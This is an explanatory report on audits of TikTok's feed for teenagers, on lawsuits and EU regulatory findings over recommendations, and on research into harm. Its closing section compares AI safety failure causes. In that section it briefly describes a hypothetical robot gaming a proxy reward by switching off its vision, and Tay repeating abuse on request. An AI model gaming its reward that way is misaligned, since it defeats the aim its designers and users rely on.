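Campaign groups have carried out most of the well-known audits of what TikTok shows teenagers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Deadly by Design* (2022) attracted the most attention. Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) used more accounts for longer, and Amnesty's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) followed it up in France. The British watchdog Global Witness examined the app's search suggestions in 2025, as Nicolaci da Costa reported in *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says*. In late 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, now named the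 Center for Countering Digital Harm, published *The Looks Trap*, about teenage boys. The group summarises the findings on its campaign page, *Protect Kids from Online Harm*.

All the accounts posed as 13-year-olds.

| Audit | Accounts | What they did | How soon harmful material appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2022 | 8, in four countries, for 30 minutes each | Watched and liked videos on body image, eating disorders and mental health | Fastest cases: suicide after 2.6 minutes, eating disorders within 8 |
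| Amnesty International, 2023 | 40 automated, for about 10 hours each, and 3 operated by hand | Rewatched videos on chosen subjects | A video of a distressed boy after 67 seconds on one hand-operated account |
| Amnesty International, 2025 | 3 operated by hand for 3 to 4 hours, and 12 automated | Rewatched videos on sadness and mental health | Suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes on two accounts and within 3 hours on all three |
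| Global Witness, 2025 | 7, in the UK | Used the search bar | Sexualised suggestions at once on three; pornography within a few clicks on all seven |
| Center for Countering Digital Harm, 2026 | 6, in three countries, for 2 hours | Paused on and liked videos on looks and fitness | Fastest cases: suicide or self-harm within 5 minutes, harmful advice on looks within 8 |

The shortest times, which make the headlines, were not typical of most accounts. In the 2022 audit, the four accounts with ordinary usernames received a total of six videos on suicide or self-harm in two hours of combined viewing. The widely quoted figure of one video "every 39 seconds" covers anything about mental health or body image, including healthy advice on losing weight. Videos about eating disorders, self-harm or suicide appeared once every 206 seconds, which is still about nine in half an hour for a supposed 13-year-old.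 The researchers did not separate videos about recovery from the rest.

The other four accounts in that audit had "loseweight" in their usernames and received 74 videos on suicide or self-harm, twelve times as many as the accounts without it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate concluded that TikTok identifies vulnerable users and capitalises on them. But the username probably doesn't explain the difference, because a system that acted on the word "loseweight" should have shown these accounts more videos on both body image and eating disorders. By the Center's own counts, they received far fewer on body image (17, compared with 87) and only slightly more on eating disorders (35, compared with 29). The researchers liked every relevant video, so one or two accounts that happened to receive self-harm videos early on could have produced much of the difference.

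The 2023 audit is more informative because it ran for ten days and had comparison groups. Reviewers examined a sample of 540 videos from the automated accounts and classed 17 percent of those from the first hour and 44 percent of those from the tenth hour as potentially harmful. This category was broad and included videos of people describing their own depression without glorifying it. Amnesty International argued that such videos can do harm in large numbers, even if a single one does not.

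One comparison group rewatched videos on mental health and on many everyday subjects, such as animals and comedy. Mental-health videos stayed below 10 percent of its feed. A teenager with varied interests may therefore see far less of this material than the headlines suggest, while one who watches little else is at much greater risk.

Halfway through, the researchers made some accounts rewatch only videos with terms they associated with overtly depressive or self-harm content. The share of mental-health videos then fell on the American accounts. For four of the five accounts, fewer than 1 percent of the recommended videos had such terms, so there was little to rewatch. This doesn't fit the idea that the feed always leads to more extreme material. But the automated accounts relied on written terms to recognise a video, and people who post about self-harm often disguise their wording, so the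 accounts may have missed some of these videos.

The 2025 tests in France measured the feed's response more directly. The researchers gave new accounts part of the viewing history of an account that a person had operated, then collected the next 201 recommendations without reacting to any of them. When sad or depressive videos made up 4.9 percent of the history, they made up almost 13 percent of the recommendations. When they made up 7.6 percent of the history, they made up 16 percent of the recommendations. Some of these videos would have appeared anyway, since all three hand-operated accounts were shown sad videos in their first five minutes, before showing any preference. The feed responded less strongly to videos on self-harm. TikTok may filter those more strictly, or there may be fewer of them to recommend.

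The latest audit moved through posts at a pace that makes its timings hard to apply to real teenagers. Faisal's *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (2026) reports that the researchers analysed 6,781 posts. If each of the six accounts scrolled for two hours, it went through about 1,130 posts, or one every six seconds. The median user would need more than twelve days to see that many. By the second hour, one post in four broke TikTok's own rules, according to the Center for Countering Digital Harm. After the researchers simulated boys becoming more anxious about their bodies, recommendations of suicide and self-harm videos increased nineteenfold.

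Global Witness used factory-reset phones with no search history, so the sexualised suggestions did not reflect anything the supposed child had watched. The accounts received them even in TikTok's "restricted mode", according to Newser's *TikTok Search Prompts Expose Teens to Adult Content* (2025). TikTok said it took immediate action once it knew of the problem, according to Capital Business' *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*.

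### TikTok's objection and the evidence from real users

TikTok disputed the 2022 audit, saying the accounts it used did not behave like real people, according to Good Morning America's *TikTok pushes harmful content to teens every 39 seconds, new report claims*. The company did not answer Amnesty International before the 2025 publication, but later objected that the method led to a predetermined outcome, according to Particle.news' *Amnesty France Files DSA Complaint*.

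The objection is partly right. Any working recommender will show more sad videos to an account that rewatches every sad video and skips the rest, and these test accounts, like those on YouTube, have narrower tastes than most children. But TikTok says it limits how concentrated a feed can become, to protect its users. An account with an extreme preference is a fair test of that claim, though it shows little about the average teenager.

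Other research gives mixed results. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used 68 accounts with interests in subjects such as vaccines and climate change, and found that TikTok quickly moved them towards popular, safe topics. It did not study self-harm or eating disorders. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* cites an experiment by Eltaher and colleagues on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, in which accounts with a stated age of 13 met harmful content faster and more often than older users' accounts did. Protections for minors should have the opposite effect. Mosnar and colleagues (2025), cited in *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), reported that audits of TikTok are hard to reproduce and remain valid only for a short time.

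Data from real users would avoid the problem of scripted behaviour, and large studies of real feeds are possible. The Independent's *Researchers seek to unravel secrets of TikTok’s addictive algorithm* describes a study in which about 350 users downloaded their histories from the app and gave them to researchers, who examined 9.2 million recommended videos. No comparable count of how much self-harm material real 13-year-olds receive seems to be public.

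Amnesty International's French branch commissioned a poll of 1,000 people aged 13 to 25 in late 2024. Of these, 69 percent had tried to avoid harmful content on social media, but only one in five said they had succeeded. The questions covered all platforms, so the answers don't show how TikTok compares with the others.

"Luis", a 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder, told Amnesty International that when he felt low, about 80 percent of his feed was about mental health, and that the sad videos kept coming after his mood improved. His account fits the way the feed learns, but Amnesty notes that it is hard to attribute a person's mental health to any one factor. A teenager who is already depressed may seek out sad videos, and the videos may then make the depression worse.

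### The "blackout challenge" deaths

The most serious accusation against the feed involves a dangerous dare called the "blackout challenge". Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old girl from Pennsylvania, died in December 2021 after attempting it. Her mother alleges in a lawsuit that TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge on Nylah's For You feed. A federal appeals court revived the case in 2024. It assumed the allegation was true to decide whether the suit could continue, but did not find that it was true.

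In June 2022 other parents sued TikTok, alleging that it had contributed to at least seven children's deaths, according to Amnesty International. According to one of the complaints, users could find the videos by searching, but the For You feed also spread them. TikTok replied that the challenge "predates [the] platform and has never been a TikTok trend".

The first half of that reply does not answer the parents' claim, because a dare can be older than the app and still reach a child through it. The second half is a factual claim that TikTok could check against its own records of which challenge videos played on each child's account, how long the child watched, and whether each video came from the feed, a search or a friend's message. None of these records seem to be public. It is well established that children died after attempting the challenge, but the public evidence on how they came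 across it comes mainly from their families' accounts and legal complaints.

Prevention depends on how the child found the videos. Blocking searches for the challenge would help if the child looked it up after hearing about it at school, but if the feed introduced it, TikTok would have to keep such videos out of recommendations. The scoring formula would not exclude them, because an alarming video can hold a child's attention as well as a harmless one. A separate filter would have to recognise the dangerous videos before the feed recommended them.

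### Age checks and time limits

Nylah Anderson was three years below the minimum age for an ordinary account. TikTok has a separate mode for younger children, which *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (2025) investigates, but it can protect only those whose true age TikTok knows. In Global Witness's tests, adult researchers posing as children entered false birth dates, and TikTok asked for no other proof. A ten-year-old can enter a false date just as easily. In 2022 the regulator Ofcom found that 16 percent of British toddlers used TikTok, according to a newspaper report that Amnesty International cites. Toddlers are unlikely to have opened accounts alone, so some parents probably helped them or shared their own.

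TikTok sets a daily limit of 60 minutes for users under 18, but the limit is voluntary and seems to have had little effect. NPR reported in October 2024 that teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107 in TikTok's own test. The figures came from documents in Kentucky's lawsuit against the company, which faulty redactions had left readable. TikTok replied that the lawsuit quoted outdated documents out of context. No newer figures showing a larger effect seem to be public.

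A daily time limit would not stop the feed from narrowing, even if teenagers obeyed it. In 2023, Amnesty International ran automated accounts for just under an hour a day, and the share of potentially harmful videos still more than doubled over ten sessions, because TikTok's recommendations also draw on what a user watched the day before.

### Breaking up repetitive content

TikTok's most relevant safeguard is meant to spread out videos that may be harmless on their own but harmful in large numbers. In a 2024 risk assessment under European Union law, the company described measures to prevent "the display of concentrated content" on subjects such as weight loss, sadness and hopelessness.

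Amnesty International looked for signs of this in France a year later. Within 15 to 20 minutes, the feeds of all three hand-operated accounts consisted almost entirely of videos related to mental health, and up to half of the videos were sad or depressive. The researchers found no evidence that TikTok interrupted the run of such videos. Three accounts can't show that the measure never works, but it failed in this test under the conditions it was supposed to address. NPR reported a similar result from an employee's experiment in the Kentucky documents. The employee followed several accounts devoted to sadness and after 20 minutes was in what the employee called a "negative" filter bubble.

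Users can also try to change the feed themselves. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with copies of an account that had been used to watch cooking videos. When the copies were used to keep watching them, 30.5 percent of the next videos were about cooking. Skipping cooking videos reduced the share to 16 percent, and marking them "Not Interested" reduced it to 4.75 percent, about the level for an account with no history. To find the "Not Interested" button, users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video.

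The effect often did not last. Some accounts that had skipped a topic for 200 videos began to watch it again. They then received significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping in all five runs on cooking, four of five on fitness and two of five on betting. The topic returned less often after "Not Interested". Responding to renewed interest is useful when the subject is cooking, but it could fill the feed of someone recovering from an eating disorder with dieting videos after one bad evening. The experiment did not test how few viewings would be enough to bring a topic back.

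TikTok also relies on removing videos that break its rules. One French mother told Amnesty International that she had spent six months reporting harmful videos and that TikTok replied in 90 percent of cases that they broke no rules. No one can judge those decisions without seeing the videos.

Companies have long pointed to safety tools like these as proof that they put young users first, as Duffy notes in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* (2026). Researchers who tested 86 such features on TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube found more than half broken, hard to find or missing, according to Priyadarshini's *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features* (2026).

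According to a sealed document disclosed in August 2026 and reported by Bloomberg, TikTok withheld a safety change from 10 percent of its American users, about 15 million people, to measure the effect on engagement (Stanciuc, *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, 2026). The group included a teenager who later died. Bell's *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment* (2026) reports that the death was a suicide and that US senators called the experiment "sinister" and demanded an explanation.

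Companies routinely withhold a new feature from some users, because comparing users with and without it is the most reliable way to measure its effect. This practice is much harder to defend when the feature is meant to protect people and the company already has good reason to think it works. The teenager was in the group without the safeguard, but that does not prove that its absence contributed to the death. The experiment did let TikTok compare millions of real users who had the safeguard with millions who did not, which no outside auditor could do. If the company also recorded how much harmful material each group received, it knows whether the safeguard worked.

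## What courts and regulators have decided about recommendations to children

A family that sues a video platform must prove that the platform's recommendations caused the harm. In the United States, the family must also show that recommending a video is the platform's own act, because a federal law usually protects platforms that only host what others post. American judges have written extensively about whose act a recommendation is, but juries have addressed causation much less because most cases settle. European regulators work under a different law and can act against a risky design without proving that it injured a particular child.

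### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Someone libelled in a post on a website can therefore sue the person who wrote it, but generally not the website. If a newspaper printed the same text as a reader's letter, the victim could sue both the reader and the newspaper.

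Congress passed Section 230 after a state court decided that the operator of an online message board could be liable for its users' defamatory posts. Rasin, a law student who has written about the TikTok litigation, describes Section 230 as a last-minute addition to a law about online pornography, intended to promote free speech and innovation.

The protection covers only information from "another" provider, and the law defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A platform therefore has no immunity for a defamatory post it writes itself. The law does not mention recommendation systems, so judges have had to decide whether a platform that picks a stranger's video for a particular child has added something of its own.

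### Anderson v. TikTok

Tawainna Anderson sued TikTok and its parent company ByteDance after her daughter Nylah died attempting the "blackout challenge", alleging negligence and a defective product. A federal trial judge in Pennsylvania dismissed the suit in 2022 because of Section 230. On August 27, 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit revived her claims about TikTok's feed. The court's rulings bind federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands.

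Judge Shwartz (2024), in *Anderson v. TikTok*, reasoned for the majority in these steps:

1. Section 230 protects a platform against suits over other people's speech, but not over its own.
2. About eight weeks earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court had considered state laws that limited how platforms arrange users' posts. It said that a platform which compiles posts according to its own editorial judgments is expressing itself, and that the First Amendment protects this expression.
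3. TikTok conceded that Anderson's complaint described an algorithm indistinguishable from the ones in *Moody*.
4. If such a compilation is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230.
5. Anderson was suing over TikTok's recommendation of the video, so Section 230 did not block her claims.

The ruling may not cover videos that children search for. According to the complaint, TikTok put the video on Nylah's feed without any specific request from her. Shwartz wrote that if Nylah had found it through the search function, TikTok might have been more like a repository of other people's videos. How a child found a video can therefore decide whether the family can sue at all, so TikTok's unpublished viewing records matter in court as well as for prevention.

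TikTok's concession that its feed did not respond to users' behaviour alone also mattered. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court had declined to say whether an algorithm that responds solely to behaviour is expressive. TikTok's lawyers might have argued that its feed falls into this unresolved category, because it relies heavily on behaviour, down to seconds of viewing. But according to the complaint, the feed also used age and other demographic details.

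The court did not decide whether the complaint's account of Nylah's death was true. It sent the case back to the trial court, and no verdict seems to be public as of early December 2026.

### Objections to the ruling

The fourth step is the weakest. An editor who chooses fifty poems for an anthology expresses their own taste, but the poets still wrote the poems. The First Amendment can protect the selection as the editor's speech while Section 230 treats each poem as information from another provider. Choosing and arranging other people's work is also much of what publishers do, so a law against treating a platform as a publisher protects it little if it loses its immunity by doing the same.

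Other appeals courts had taken this view. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that using algorithms to arrange and display users' content did not make Facebook the creator of that content, even if nobody had asked to see it. Shwartz acknowledged possible conflicts with decisions by seven other circuits and with the Third Circuit's own earlier decision about America Online, but pointed out that they all came before *Moody*.

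Law professor Eric Goldman criticized the ruling in a blog post, *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (2024), saying that holding "the wrong entities" liable does not serve justice. He is right to worry about the ruling's breadth, since nearly every large platform now ranks what it shows.

McBrien, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, agrees with the court that Section 230 should not block claims about TikTok's own algorithmic design. However, he objects to the court's reliance on the First Amendment (*In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, 2024).

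That reliance could also help TikTok later, because if its recommendations are its own speech, the company can argue that the Constitution protects them. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* says that the more a feed counts as the platform's expression, the less Section 230 covers it. Awkwardly, a platform that applies safety standards to its feed may lose its immunity because it is plainly exercising editorial judgment, while one that blindly follows users' behaviour has a better argument for keeping it.

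Platforms had invited this kind of ruling, though, by calling the feed their own speech when a state tried to regulate it and other people's speech when a parent sued. Justice Clarence Thomas had complained about this inconsistency in a separate case weeks earlier, and Shwartz quoted him.

The third judge on the panel, Paul Matey, proposed a different rule, under which TikTok would be immune for hosting the videos but not for knowingly distributing and recommending ones it knew could be harmful. This resembles an old distinction in libel law, under which booksellers are liable only for books they know or should know are libellous. Anderson alleges that TikTok knew children had already died after seeing such videos on their feeds. Matey's rule is better in that it focuses on that knowledge instead of on whether an algorithm's recommendations count as speech. However, anyone could put a platform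 on notice by complaining, and the platform might then remove lawful videos to be safe.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Lawyers in California used another approach to get around Section 230. They sued over features that platforms build themselves, such as autoplay and endless feeds, rather than over what the videos showed.

The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, said she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine and was on social media "all day long" as a child. She said she became addicted and that this worsened her mental health problems. She sued YouTube, TikTok, Instagram's owner Meta, and Snapchat's owner Snap. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial for undisclosed sums, so the jury made no finding about TikTok.

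On March 25, 2026, after a trial of about five weeks, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. The jurors also found that the companies knew their platforms' design or operation was dangerous to minors, or likely to be, and did not adequately warn of the danger. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports these additional findings. Two of the twelve jurors consistently sided with the companies, but California required only nine to agree on each claim.

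| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responsibility | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Compensation, if divided by responsibility | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |

The sums are trivial for companies of this size, but the verdict matters because thousands of similar suits are pending. Lawyers on both sides use early trials like this one to estimate what the rest are worth.

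Meta argued that Kaley's problems came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. After the verdict a spokesperson said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". This is a good argument that Instagram was not the only cause, but Kaley did not have to prove that it was. As in the Benavides trial over Autopilot, the jury could hold a company responsible for part of the harm.

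In its defence, YouTube said that it is a video service like television, not a social network, and that Kaley had watched Shorts, its endlessly scrolling feed, for an average of about one minute a day. That figure weakens any claim that the endless feed hooked her. But Shorts only appeared in 2020, when she was about 14, so the figure does not cover what she watched on YouTube as a small child. Google's spokesperson said the verdict misrepresented "a responsibly built streaming platform".

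The judge told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen, because of Section 230. Their verdict is therefore not a finding that YouTube recommended harmful videos to her. But design probably can't be separated from content so neatly. Autoplay would hardly keep a child watching if the next video bored her, and the recommender is designed to find videos that won't bore her. During the trial, lawyers for both companies repeatedly questioned whether the evidence covered matters that Section 230 protects.

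In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial. Meta and then YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The notices did not include the companies' arguments. If a higher court decides that autoplay and endless feeds are merely ways of publishing other people's videos, many of the pending suits could fail along with this one.

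### Settlements since the verdict

A second Los Angeles trial would have tested whether another jury agreed, but the defendants settled before there was a verdict. The plaintiffs, two teenagers known as S.J. and K.D.B., also said that social media addiction had contributed to their mental health problems. Meta settled with both in October 2026, as CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* reports. TikTok and YouTube's parent company had already settled when Snap, the last remaining defendant, did so on November 2, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* adds that the court was still choosing a jury.

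The largest settlement came from a case that American states brought against Meta alone. The trial began in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026, with four states going first. They accused the company of violating consumer protection laws, and 29 states said it had illegally collected children's data. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) explains that the jury was only advisory and that the judge would have made the final ruling. Eight days after the trial began, Meta settled for up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. The judge has approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

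The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes Meta must make for users under 18. By default, they will have two hours a day on its apps and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift these limits. Meta must also offer teenagers a feed without algorithmic personalisation. TikTok's 60-minute limit is voluntary and hardly reduced use in the company's own test.

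TikTok and YouTube are not parties to Meta's settlement, but about $5 billion of it depends on them and Snap accepting equivalent rules and comparable payments, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). If they do, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and its night-time block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This condition gives the states a reason to pursue the other companies and protects Meta from losing teenagers to rivals with looser limits. No such agreement by TikTok or YouTube seems to be public.

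Critics think the settlement does not change the central design. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, noted that it does not address infinite scroll. Meetali Jain of the campaign group Tech Justice Law objected that it relies too much on parents instead of changing the default algorithms. An option to turn off personalisation will help only the teenagers who use it, and those who find the feed hardest to stop watching may be the least likely to do so.

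An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed this but told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. The public may therefore never learn whether the new limits improved anyone's health.

### The European case against TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and to take reasonable measures against them. The European Commission, which enforces the act, does not have to show that TikTok's feed injured a particular teenager. Because the duty concerns how TikTok designs and runs its service, the Commission also does not have to decide whether a recommendation is TikTok's own speech.

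On February 6, 2026, two years into its investigation, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "addictive design" broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. The Commission also considered TikTok's time limits too easy to dismiss and said its parental controls required time and skill from parents. The Commission thought TikTok should disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender.

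TikTok called this a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to challenge it. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its annual worldwide turnover. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) applies this limit to TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025. The maximum fine on that amount would be about $11 billion.

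The Commission went further on November 6, 2026, with a preliminary finding about the For You feed itself. The more users interact with a type of video, the more of it the feed shows them, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Investigators concluded that TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments but had not analysed them properly. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

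The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to what users say they want and make the controls easier to reach (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Dropping viewing time could change which videos TikTok recommends. In the invented example, the video about feeling worthless beat the dog clip because the girl would watch it for longer. Without the points for viewing time, the dog clip wins by 3.1 to 1.6.

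It would not solve the whole problem, because a teenager who presses "like" on sad videos would still receive more of them. Many people also rarely press anything, so TikTok would know much less about what they enjoy. Their feeds might become duller or more like everyone else's.

The Commission considers existing tools such as the "Not interested" button ineffective at reducing how often harmful videos appear. The button worked well in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, at least on cooking videos, but users had to find it and keep using it. Both findings can be true if few people use the button.

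TikTok said the November findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control". The company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The Commission had not made a final decision or imposed a fine by early December 2026.

Lisa Dittmer of Amnesty International notes that the findings closely match her organisation's audits. Those audits reveal little about the average teenager, but they suit a case like this because TikTok's legal duty also covers vulnerable minors. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) calls for the case to lead to binding design rules for the whole industry instead of quick fixes by one company.

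### Do recommendations cause psychological harm?

A court has to decide whether a product harmed one person, while most researchers study whether it harms people in general. The Los Angeles jurors heard about Kaley's childhood, her treatment and her use of each app in more detail than any survey covers. They only had to find that the companies' negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in harming her. Their verdict is evidence about her, but it can't show how many other children were harmed, and two of the jurors disagreed with it.

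Surveys have repeatedly found that teenagers who use social media more tend to report somewhat worse mental health, but it is unclear from this which came first. An unhappy teenager may spend more time online, and a difficult home can cause both the unhappiness and the time online, much as Meta argued about Kaley.

The link is also small on average. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 (the square root of 0.004), where 1 is a perfect relationship. But the surveys covered digital technology in general, so an hour of messaging friends counted the same as an hour of watching videos about self-harm.

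Experiments can show causation because researchers randomly choose who cuts down on social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth With Emotional Distress* (2023), Thai, Davis and colleagues asked distressed students aged 17 to 25 to limit themselves to an hour a day for three weeks. The students came to feel better about their looks and weight than a group that carried on as usual.

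Neither experiment involved young children, and participants knew they were cutting down, which may have influenced their answers. More importantly, someone who leaves an app gives up friends' posts, messages and notifications as well as the recommender. The improvement could have come from losing any of these, or from whatever the person did with the free time.

To isolate the recommender's effect, researchers would have to let people keep using the app and change only how it chooses posts. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this on Facebook and Instagram by giving some adults a chronological feed for three months. Those adults spent much less time on the platforms, so the algorithm keeps people there. But the study focused on political attitudes, which barely changed, and it can't show how such a switch would affect a depressed fourteen-year-old. TikTok reportedly withheld a safety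 change from some users as an experiment, which might provide better evidence of harm.

Averages can also hide large differences among children. For *The Effect of Social Media on Well-Being Differs from Adolescent to Adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) questioned 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day for a week. After browsing social media, 46 percent tended to feel better, 44 percent felt no different and 10 percent felt worse. Ten percent of 63 is only about six teenagers, so the exact shares are uncertain, and a week is too short to detect lasting harm.

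Small average effects are still compatible with serious harm to a minority. If recommendations lowered the well-being of one teenager in twenty by a full standard deviation, a severe decline, and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations, less than the change in the Facebook experiment. The audits of TikTok make such a pattern plausible, because TikTok showed many more sad videos to accounts that lingered on them than to accounts with varied interests.

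*Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a research review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, concluded that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. The review, by a body that advises the US government, accepted that social media could harm some adolescents. Companies tend to quote the conclusion about the whole population, while plaintiffs' lawyers tend to quote the one about harm to some adolescents. To find out how many are harmed, researchers would need to randomly vary the feeds of teenagers who are already struggling and measure their health over months, which they could not do without the platforms' cooperation.

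## Causes the four cases are said to share

Investigators, journalists and courts examined these failures separately, but writers on AI safety often attribute them to a few common causes. If these writers are right, a developer who guards against those causes can prevent very different kinds of harm. Most of the proposed causes fit two or three of the cases at least in part, but none fits all four well.

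### The proposed causes

The classic list of technical causes comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities. The paper defines an accident as a case where a designer had a certain task in mind but the system produced "harmful and unexpected results". Its running example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Methods the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, an example of distribution shift. The worst errors of this kind occur when the system gives no sign that it is operating in conditions it was not trained for.

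The robot also shows the danger of using a proxy. If its designer rewards it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from American health care. A program used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not notice that their proxy concealed it.

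A developer can also go wrong by counting all errors equally when some do much more harm than others. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that designers have to make a value judgment about which errors matter most. In one of their examples, from 2015, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find students in Britain who had sent someone else to take their English test. It classed 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the government began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 percent. If those estimates apply to the invalid results, between roughly 340 and 10,000 of them were wrong. Wrongly cancelling a student's visa did far more harm than missing one cheat.

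Some products fail because people use them in ways the designers should have expected. In one year, the Las Vegas police ran almost half of their facial recognition searches on unsuitable photos, which made false matches more likely. Raji and colleagues argue that designers can prevent such misuse with instructions, warnings or error messages. In this case, the software could have rejected the photos.

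People assigned to oversee an AI system may not do it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The operator who was there to take over had been looking at a phone throughout the trip. Managers could check afterwards how operators had behaved, but they rarely did.

Critics often complain that companies release AI products after too little testing. Raji and Dobbe describe Uber's car and Tesla's Autopilot as products in "public beta-testing", meaning the companies were still finding faults while other people shared the road with the cars. Hundreds of hospitals used a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outside researchers found that its predictions were poorly calibrated for other hospitals, as Raji and colleagues report.

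The last complaint is that companies respond to failures by removing a function instead of fixing it. The New York Times described this as common in the industry and gave Microsoft as another example, because it limited how people could use the chatbot in its Bing search engine after inappropriate conversations. This kind of repair can explain why the underlying fault remains, but not why the original failure happened.

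### The causes tested against the cases

In the table, "unknown" means that the company has not published what an outsider would need to judge.

| Proposed cause | Google Photos | Tay | Tesla crashes | Recommendations to children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Probably. Two former employees said the training photos included too few Black people. | Partly. Twitter users were more hostile than Microsoft's testers, but Tay would have repeated abuse for anyone who asked. | Partly. Fire engines parked at an angle are rare in traffic, but carmakers had long designed cruise control to ignore most stationary objects. | Hardly. The recommender keeps learning from the people it serves. |
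| A proxy in place of the aim | No. The label was wrong by Google's own standard. | Unknown. Microsoft did not say what it tuned Tay to maximise. | Yes, in the check on drivers, which measured steering force instead of attention. No, in the detection of obstacles. | Yes. Viewing time stood in for what viewers value. |
| Errors counted equally though their harms differ | Probably. Google's 2013 system dropped labels that were often wrong, however mild or grave the error. | Unknown. Microsoft said it had built in filters, but not what they covered. | No. Engineers accepted missed obstacles to avoid needless braking, assuming that the driver was watching. | Partly. A minute of distress counted as much as a minute of pleasure, but YouTube demoted some harmful material separately. |
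| Foreseeable misuse | No. Alciné used the app as Google intended. | Yes. Gawker had exploited a similar weakness a year earlier. | Yes. NHTSA reached this conclusion. | Partly. Children predictably use a parent's account or enter a false birth date, but a teenager who lingers on sad videos is using the feed normally. |
| Oversight in name only | No. The app applied labels automatically, with no supervisor to fail. | Partly. Staff could switch Tay off but could not read about 100 tweets a minute. | Yes. Drivers had to supervise, but the car's checks let them stop watching. | Partly. Small children depend on a parent to notice a bad video, and the parent is often busy. |
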